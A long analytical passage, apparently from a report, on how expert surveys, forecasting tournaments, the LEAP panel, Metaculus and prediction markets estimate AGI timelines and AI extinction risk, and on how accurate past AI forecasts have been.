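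AI Impacts also asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run, assuming it will exist at some point. Respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5%. Respondents also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

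| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The medians agree fairly well and suggest that the typical respondent did not consider the risk negligible. The means are much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. An analyst could therefore report either 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean) from the same answers.

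In the third row, the group asked about loss of control gave the higher median and mean. This is a contradiction, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 wave showed the same pattern. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe, much as added detail does in a scenario.

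None of these questions measures the probability of extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, Grace accepts that respondents may have put most of their probability on disasters other than extinction. News reports that present the answers as a "5% risk of extinction" go beyond what the researchers said.

### Would the other 85% have answered differently?

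The most common objection is that people worried about AI may be more likely to take the survey. AI Impacts replies that its 15% response rate is normal for such a large mailing, and that another recent survey of AI researchers had a rate of only 4%. The invitation didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered any question, 95% finished the survey, so few quit over the questions about extinction.

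Its best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. This group is unlikely to include people with a long-standing concern about AI risk, but its median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. AI safety enthusiasts therefore can't have produced the headline result by responding in large numbers.

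Sceptics may still have chosen not to take part. AI Impacts looked up public information on samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. Most of these characteristics had little connection with people's answers, which is reassuring, but AI Impacts couldn't tell from public information whether someone thought the whole subject wasn't worth taking seriously.

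Such sceptics would have to make up roughly a sixth of the non-respondents to pull the median below 5%. About 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Suppose a tenth of the non-respondents declined because of their opinions and would all have answered below 5%, while everyone else resembled the respondents. Then 53% of all the researchers would still give at least 5%. If a sixth of the non-respondents were sceptics of this kind, that share would fall just below half.

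AI Impacts suggests that about a tenth of non-respondents might decline for reasons of opinion, and considers even that unlikely. Its evidence is thin, since only 12 people in 2024 explained why they had declined, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from such research. Non-response probably hasn't created the concern about catastrophe, but the difference between a median of 5% and one of 3% isn't established.

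### Guesses in sixteen minutes

The respondents are experts in AI but have shown no particular skill at forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly. About 200 respondents said an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible, and AI Impacts removed those answers.

Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. That is true when people err in different directions, because their mistakes partly cancel out, but a question's wording pushes a whole group the same way. More than 800 people answered each version of the timing question for every task, and the averages were still 17 and 34 years. A larger sample would measure both averages more precisely but would not bring them closer together.

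Respondents also had little time. The whole survey took about 15 minutes, and the questions about four narrow tasks alone required twelve numbers. The $50 payment didn't depend on accuracy, unlike the rewards in some forecasting panels. AI Impacts had tested the questions by asking people to think aloud while answering, which helps catch misunderstandings.

More thought might not lower researchers' estimates of risk. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. However, worried people tend to think more about the subject, so this doesn't show how careful reasoning would change a typical researcher's answer.

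Critics also suspect that people write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. In one survey of the public, people gave much lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages. AI Impacts replies that somebody who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. That is sensible, but only a test on researchers could settle the question.

The *FAQ* describes the forecasts as rough estimates and gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about catastrophe. This reason is strong because it depends only on respondents reporting their opinions honestly. The second is that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. This supports using the survey as one input among several,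 but it gives no reason to prefer 2047 to 2116.

### How the sample moves the number

A very different group, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety, answered a similar question in February 2026, before an invitation-only meeting on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The closest question in the 2023 survey, which asked about the next 100 years, had a median answer of 5%.

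Some of this fivefold difference comes from the questions, since the 2026 one covered every cause, including nuclear war, while the 2023 one covered only AI. More than two years had also passed. But the choice of respondents probably matters most. The organisers invited people who work on existential risk, many of whom chose that work because they already thought the danger was serious. They may also know more about it than other researchers, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Their answers are well above even the 9% median among the AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject.

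The same group gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. That is easier than automating every occupation, but it would be surprising if the last tenth of jobs accounted for the whole 83 years between 2033 and 2116.

People who attend an event on AI existential risk can be even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of attendees at one such event at Harvard University. Before the event began, their median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was in the 40–60% range. The wording again differed slightly, but people who choose to attend such an event are clearly not a random sample.

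Surveys of similar researchers can produce different results. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022, and the respondents' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* contrasts this with its own median of 5% and notes that the questions were not identical.

Selection can push answers towards optimism as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are hopeful about the field's potential. Employees of AI companies are one group to check. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. These figures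 are shares of people who expect an outcome, so an analyst can't use them as scenario probabilities. If every member of the public put the chance at 45%, the share expecting it would be zero, because everyone would think it more likely not to happen.

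## What do forecasting tournaments, expert panels and public platforms measure?

Unlike AI Impacts, the organisers of forecasting tournaments, expert panels and public platforms usually reward accuracy, give forecasters more time and let them revise their answers. This works well for questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody can check in 2026 who is right about 2100. For such distant questions, organisers use various substitutes for comparing forecasts with outcomes, and an analyst needs to know which one they used to get a number before attaching it to a scenario.

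### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were superforecasters and 89 were experts, some in AI and others in other catastrophic risks. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their probabilities throughout, and the organisers gave prizes for good written explanations.

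The median superforecaster's final estimate was a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert's was 3%. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so the 3% isn't comparable with the 5% from AI Impacts' survey, which also covered permanent disempowerment. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Someone writing an AI disaster scenario could therefore take either 0.38% or 2.13% from the same people.

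Ordinary scoring rules don't work for a question like this, because the organisers would have to wait more than seventy years to pay anyone, and nobody would be alive to be paid if the answer were yes. The organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted the median answers of the superforecasters and the experts, and the organisers rewarded those whose predictions came closest. If the experts' median was 3%, a participant who had predicted 4% scored better than one who had predicted 15%, regardless of the eventual outcome.

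The method assumes that if careful people are all looking for the best answer, a participant can best predict their answers by looking for it too. But a participant can also score well by guessing what others will find respectable. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%. Anyone who expected the experts to stay near that figure would have predicted their answers fairly well without thinking about AI.

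There is some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-run questions, which is a reason to use the scores to pick out the best forecasters. Among superforecasters with scores in the top fifth, the median estimate of extinction risk was only 0.088%. However, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which would have lowered their scores. Selecting the top scorers therefore removes many of the most worried people, which could lower the median even if those people were right about AI.

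### Why neither side moved

After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants searched for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and could do so because they would never face the embarrassment of being wrong about the distant future. In support, they point out that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This pattern can also be explained without such bias, since somebody who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s should give a high probability for 2100 and an ordinary one for 2030.

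There are other possible reasons. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of the tournament's 59 questions, which left little time for the few disagreements that mattered most. The two groups also came from different circles. Among the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

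Part of the dispute was about whether very powerful AI would arrive at all. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a median extinction risk of 0.225%, which rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would appear by 2070. The 1% figure is the better starting point for a scenario that already includes AGI, because the lower figure also covers many futures in which AGI arrives after 2070 or never.

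All of these forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later reported that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-run questions, so their track records are no reason to prefer either group's long-run forecast.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people roughly once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute chose the kind of experts policymakers would consult. It also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

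Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which has five or six questions. Superforecasters receive half as much and spend 90 minutes. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, measured by proper scoring rules, and for well-reasoned explanations. The accuracy prizes give panellists a good reason to think hard about the end of 2026, but a much weaker one for 2050.

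As in other surveys, some groups were more willing to take part than others. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the experts in the original sample, and only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to answers from overrepresented groups and more to those from underrepresented ones, and the main results hardly changed. That is reassuring, although reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

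On many questions, panellists give a range as well as a central estimate, so Murphy and colleagues can separate each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. Both account for about half of the total variation. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts expected 9% or less and another quarter expected 30% or more. A typical expert's own range is therefore too narrow to represent the panel.

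LEAP also has three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and the moderate one lies in between. In the first wave, experts expected on average that 28% of panellists would choose the slow scenario in 2030 and 23% the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The institute at first misreported these shares as probabilities and later corrected *Introducing LEAP*.

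### AGI by 2050, with a condition

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 performance. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

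Panellists forecast when the panel would agree that such a system exists, not when it would exist. They gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened at all. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

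It would be wrong to report this as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050". The 2050 applies only within the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. By the same calculation, it is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it passes 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the median answers to two questions needn't belong to the same person.)

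The panel may also take time to agree after the technology arrives. People still argue about what counts as intelligence, and a panellist who expects a long argument about AGI should give a later year for the panel's agreement than for the system itself. The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches the best-known date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but the match means very little because the survey question included physical tasks and didn't require anyone to sell the machines or agree about them.

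The institute also repeated a question from its first wave about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists divided 100% among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity a technology of the century (8), agriculture a technology of the millennium (9) and the rise of humans a technology of the epoch (10). In 2026, experts gave an average of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. These are close to proper scenario probabilities, since the levels don't overlap and the question sets a date, although it will take judgement to decide whether AI in 2040 is more like electricity or agriculture.

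Among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Most individuals moved by less than a full level, and 11% of the experts and superforecasters lowered their estimates by more than a level. The superforecasters' average rose noticeably after nine months of news, whereas four months of argument in 2022 had not changed superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. The questions are very different, but this fits the idea that people revise long-run views more readily when events surprise them than when opponents argue with them. Events have continued to surprise forecasters since then. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives several LEAP forecasts that AI had already overtaken by October.

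### Forecasts within a scenario

Later waves used the three scenarios in a way that suits scenario writers better. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panellists made conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of an outcome on the assumption that a given scenario occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

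| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without any assumption about progress, the experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Combined with their estimates for rapid and slow progress, these figures put a rough limit on how likely the experts think rapid progress is. Suppose one person held all the median views and thought moderate progress at least as dangerous as slow progress. If that person gave rapid progress a 25% chance, the overall risk by 2050 would be at least 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%, where 5% is the risk under rapid progress and 1% the risk under slow progress. A higher chance of rapid progress would push the total above the 2% the experts gave. The 2030 figures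 give a limit of 24%. Medians from a whole panel needn't obey this arithmetic, but it is a useful check for anyone who gives the rapid scenario a 50% chance while citing LEAP for its risks.

The tenth wave, in June and July, applied the same method to benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 under rapid AI progress and 85 under slow progress. The median forecast for economic growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 5% a year under rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

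Numbers like these can add detail to a scenario without implying how likely it is, but they are hard to check. If progress to 2030 turns out to be slow, nobody will learn whether the forecasts for rapid progress were accurate. Faster AI progress also may not cause the whole difference between the forecasts, since a world with rapid progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways, such as how much governments invest in science.

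### How Metaculus calculates a date

Anyone can open an account on Metaculus and answer its questions. For a question about a date, each forecaster draws a curve that spreads probability over the possible years. Metaculus averages the curves and displays the median date of that average.

Metaculus gives newer forecasts much more weight in its average. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest to newest, and gives the nth one a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,800 forecasts, the newest 180 would have almost 90% of the weight, and the newest 57 about half. This keeps the result up to date, since many people answer once and never return. But it also means that the predicted date depends mostly on far fewer people than "1,800 forecasters" suggests, and a few dozen people who return after a piece of news can move it considerably.

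The incentives favour questions that resolve soon. Metaculus (2026) offers $5,000 in prizes for its autumn cup, which ends on 1 January 2027, while its main AGI question may stay open until 2199. A forecaster who cares about prizes or a good record will work on next month's questions before updating a guess about the 2030s. Collective forecasts on four platforms have matched outcomes fairly well over periods from hours to years, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), but nobody has a comparable record for decades.

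Some participants are now AI systems. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes others that trade on prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute has launched a dashboard of catastrophic-risk forecasts made entirely by AI models. These forecasts may well be good, but a model can read what people have already published about AGI, so an analyst shouldn't count its agreement with those people as an independent opinion.

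### How market prices form

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 20 cents, anyone who thinks the event has a 30% chance expects to make 10 cents by buying it. Buying pushes the price up until buyers and sellers balance, so for an event next month the price is usually a reasonable estimate of the probability.

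For distant events, a market's price can differ from the probability that traders believe, because they have to tie up their money. For example, every trader might think AGI has a 60% chance of existing by the end of 2046, and be able to earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in twenty years would be worth about 46 cents to them today, so a contract that pays $1 if AGI exists by then would be worth 0.6 × 46, or about 27 cents. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if AGI does not exist by then, would be worth about 18 cents. If the two contracts together cost $1, traders gain by buying the first only if its price is below 27 cents, and by buying the second only if the price of the first is above 82 cents. The first contract's price could stay anywhere between 27 and 82 cents without giving any trader a reason to correct it. A market can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money that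 traders tie up.

Prediction markets have further difficulties with AI questions. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so the price of such a contract would be close to zero whatever people believed. Traders who expect AGI to make everybody rich will value an extra dollar less in that world, so they will pay less for a contract on AGI than their beliefs alone would justify. Traders who plan to sell within a year mostly need to predict what other traders will think rather than when AGI will arrive. All traders have to trust that the market will still exist and will judge the outcome fairly. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that both markets and Metaculus cover too few questions and that disputes over resolution criteria can spoil the answers.

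### What counts as AGI on the platforms

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). To meet its criteria, a single system must pass a fairly weak version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, and resolve ambiguous pronouns in a set of test sentences. It must also score at about the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. At the end of October 2025, the median forecast was 17 October 2027.

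Hardly anyone would call that AGI. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick thought in February 2026 that different AI models had, between them, already met every criterion except the video game. The date may therefore depend on whether anyone takes the trouble to have one system play an old game under the stated conditions. Using that date for a scenario in which AI transforms the economy would be a mistake.

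The harder question is Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges know how to expose machines. It must also assemble a model car from instructions and do very well on a broad test of academic knowledge and a set of programming problems. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page shows a median forecast of September 2032 as of 15 March 2026.

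Metaculus's criteria are closer to what most people mean by AGI, but Longterm Wiki notes that a system that meets them all may still not be good enough at acting on its own to replace workers. AI could also do most office work better than people while no robot can assemble the model car in Metaculus's criteria, which would satisfy LEAP's definition but not Metaculus's. LEAP's median is around twenty-five years later than Metaculus's once the 20% chance of no agreement before 2100 is included, and we can't tell how much of that gap comes from the definitions and how much from the forecasters.

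The date has also moved a lot. In 2023 it was October 2031, about 25 years earlier than a year before, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In February 2025 Metaculus gave April 2030, with a 25% chance by October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. By October 2025, the median had moved later, to October 2033. Some of these changes probably reflect real news, and others may only reflect which forecasters had updated recently. Anyone who quotes the date should also give the day they looked it up.

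Manifold, a play-money market, has a copy of the harder question with the same criteria. In April 2026 it showed 2036, more than three years later than Metaculus. Its traders may not be more sceptical, because Manifold displays the mean and Metaculus the median. If a forecaster with a median of 2032 moved 10 percentage points of probability from 2035 to 2080, the mean would shift 4.5 years later and the median would stay the same.

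The table sets out what each source measures, with the most recent dated figures for the two Metaculus questions.

| Source | Who answers | Incentive | Exact event | Answer | Date of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters and experts | Rewards for predicting others' answers; prizes for explanations | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) | October 2022 |
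| LEAP, wave 8 | Invited experts | Fee; accuracy prizes, mostly for short-run questions | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80%; if it happens, median year 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP, wave 9 | Invited experts | As above | By 2050, an AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2%; 5% if progress to 2030 is rapid | May–June 2026 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Volunteers | Points and reputation | One system passes four tests, including a video game | Median October 2027 | October 2025 |
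| Metaculus, general AI | Volunteers | Points and reputation | One system passes a hard Turing test and tests of robotics, knowledge and programming | Median September 2032 | March 2026 |
| Manifold | Volunteer traders | Play money | Same as the row above | Mean 2036 | April 2026 |

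## How accurate have AI forecasts been, and what does accuracy show about the long run?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress since 2022. This record is relevant to estimating how likely a fast scenario is over the next few years. It is much weaker evidence about the dangers of AI by 2100, because people who make accurate three-year forecasts disagree widely about those dangers.

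### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is best known for its estimates of extinction risk, but it also included short-run questions about AI, climate technology and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute counted 38 of these that had resolved by mid-2025, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the accuracy study that followed in September 2025.

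The table shows how likely participants considered four AI results that later occurred. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
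| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but all four depended on whether language models would improve faster than people expected. The results are therefore closer to a single surprise, to which the experts gave about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the experts a product about 65 times the superforecasters', but that comparison would be valid only if the results were independent.

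Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, but the experts did worse on some other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

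Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

Many of the questions suited these rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. But Wright and Goodwin describe a similar result in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Across about 28,000 political and economic predictions, experts usually did no better than simple statistical models. An analyst whose scenario probabilities depart from a trend should therefore have a specific reason.

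### Task length at the end of 2026

Forecasters who extend a trend must still choose which one. LEAP, the institute's monthly expert panel, faced this choice in April and May 2026, when it forecast METR's measure of task length for the end of the year. METR fits a curve to each AI system's results to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which the system would succeed 50% or 80% of the time.

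The record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is close to the average rate from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's earlier chart. At that rate, 1.5 hours would have grown to more than six over the same period.

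METR has since added much longer tasks to its test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best systems can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is the length for 50% success, the length for 80% success is shorter. Earlier in 2026 the two records were about 12 hours and 1.5 hours, and at the same ratio, a 40-hour week at 50% would mean five hours at 80%. All three groups' forecasts were too low even in that case, and if the week is already the 80% length, they were too low by a factor of more than ten.

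These conversions are rough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the older set of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could change the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changed. Such an error wouldn't make the forecasts more accurate, because the panel was predicting METR's published figure and the same error would affect the 1.5 hours the panel started from.

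Forecasters who follow AI closely made a similar mistake. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% length of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record was then about five hours, but it rose to 12 within weeks. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too conservative. Still, results at the edge of that range should occur fairly often, so this one miss doesn't show that Cotra's probabilities were badly calibrated.

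Progress can also be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute ones, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Other things being equal, the length of tasks that systems can complete should have grown more slowly once they passed 30 minutes. It grew faster, which suggests that the underlying improvement in AI accelerated too.

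All of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, and AI systems do much worse on others. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work, where the 80% length comes out at only about 12 and 9 minutes. (Naam contrasts these with 26.7 hours on benchmarks in September. That figure is a reconstruction from another index, so it can't be used to score LEAP's forecast.)

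Forecasting questions with quick, clear answers are often about tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI improves fastest at those tasks. Forecasters have underestimated AI on such questions, but they may not be underestimating its effects on jobs or economic growth. LEAP's questions about adoption will be a better test of that. For example, the median expert expected driverless vehicles to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027.

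### A Millennium Prize problem, with fine print

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

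AI solved one of the seven within a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026), AI agents found a case in which they do, and OpenAI checked the proof by computer.

Even so, LEAP's 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. For the Navier–Stokes proof, that means September 2028 at the earliest. If people contributed too, five specialist mathematicians would have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that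 the proof was unlikely to have been possible without it.

The forecasts score very differently on the official outcome than on what AI did. A "no" for 2027 gives the median expert a Brier penalty of 0.01. If the question had asked whether AI would produce a proof by then, the penalty would have been 0.81. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the article, noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. If the 2030 question resolves as "yes", his penalty will be 0.36 and the median expert's penalty will be 0.64.

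LEAP's median of 20% for 2030 combines two different reasons for doubt, so it would be a mistake to read it as the chance of a major mathematical discovery by AI. Some panellists gave low numbers because they thought the Clay Institute would be slow to recognise a solution, and it did take more than seven years to recognise the only earlier one. Others thought, wrongly, that current AI couldn't do such work at all.

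Other platforms used different rules. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust about 2100?

The Forecasting Research Institute examined whether the most accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament saw more or less danger in the long run. It divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

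Some long-run estimates may still be better than others. Most of the 38 questions had little to do with whether people could lose control of AI, so people who answered them well may not be better at estimating that risk. With only 38 questions, luck also has a large effect on the scores. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates was 0.3, and the correlation between skill and scores was only 0.5. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates would then be 0.15, which a study of 169 people would fail to detect about half the time.

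The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress are more relevant, but they explain only part of the disagreement about extinction. Even when the superforecasters assumed that AGI or something similar would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the risk was 1%, below the AI experts' 3%. Superforecasters who came to expect AGI much sooner might still think it far less dangerous than the experts do.

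More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no help in choosing between them.

### Political forecasts after 25 years

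Researchers can rarely score long-range forecasts, because somebody has to collect them and then wait decades. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions.

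The table gives average Brier scores over the three periods (lower is better). The last column shows what someone would have scored by giving every case the same probability, equal to how often such changes happened. No forecaster could have known that frequency in advance.

| Subject | Specialists | Others | Same probability for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
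| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Both groups therefore had some skill over these periods. The nuclear specialists did better than the others mainly because they were better at telling risky countries from safe ones. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

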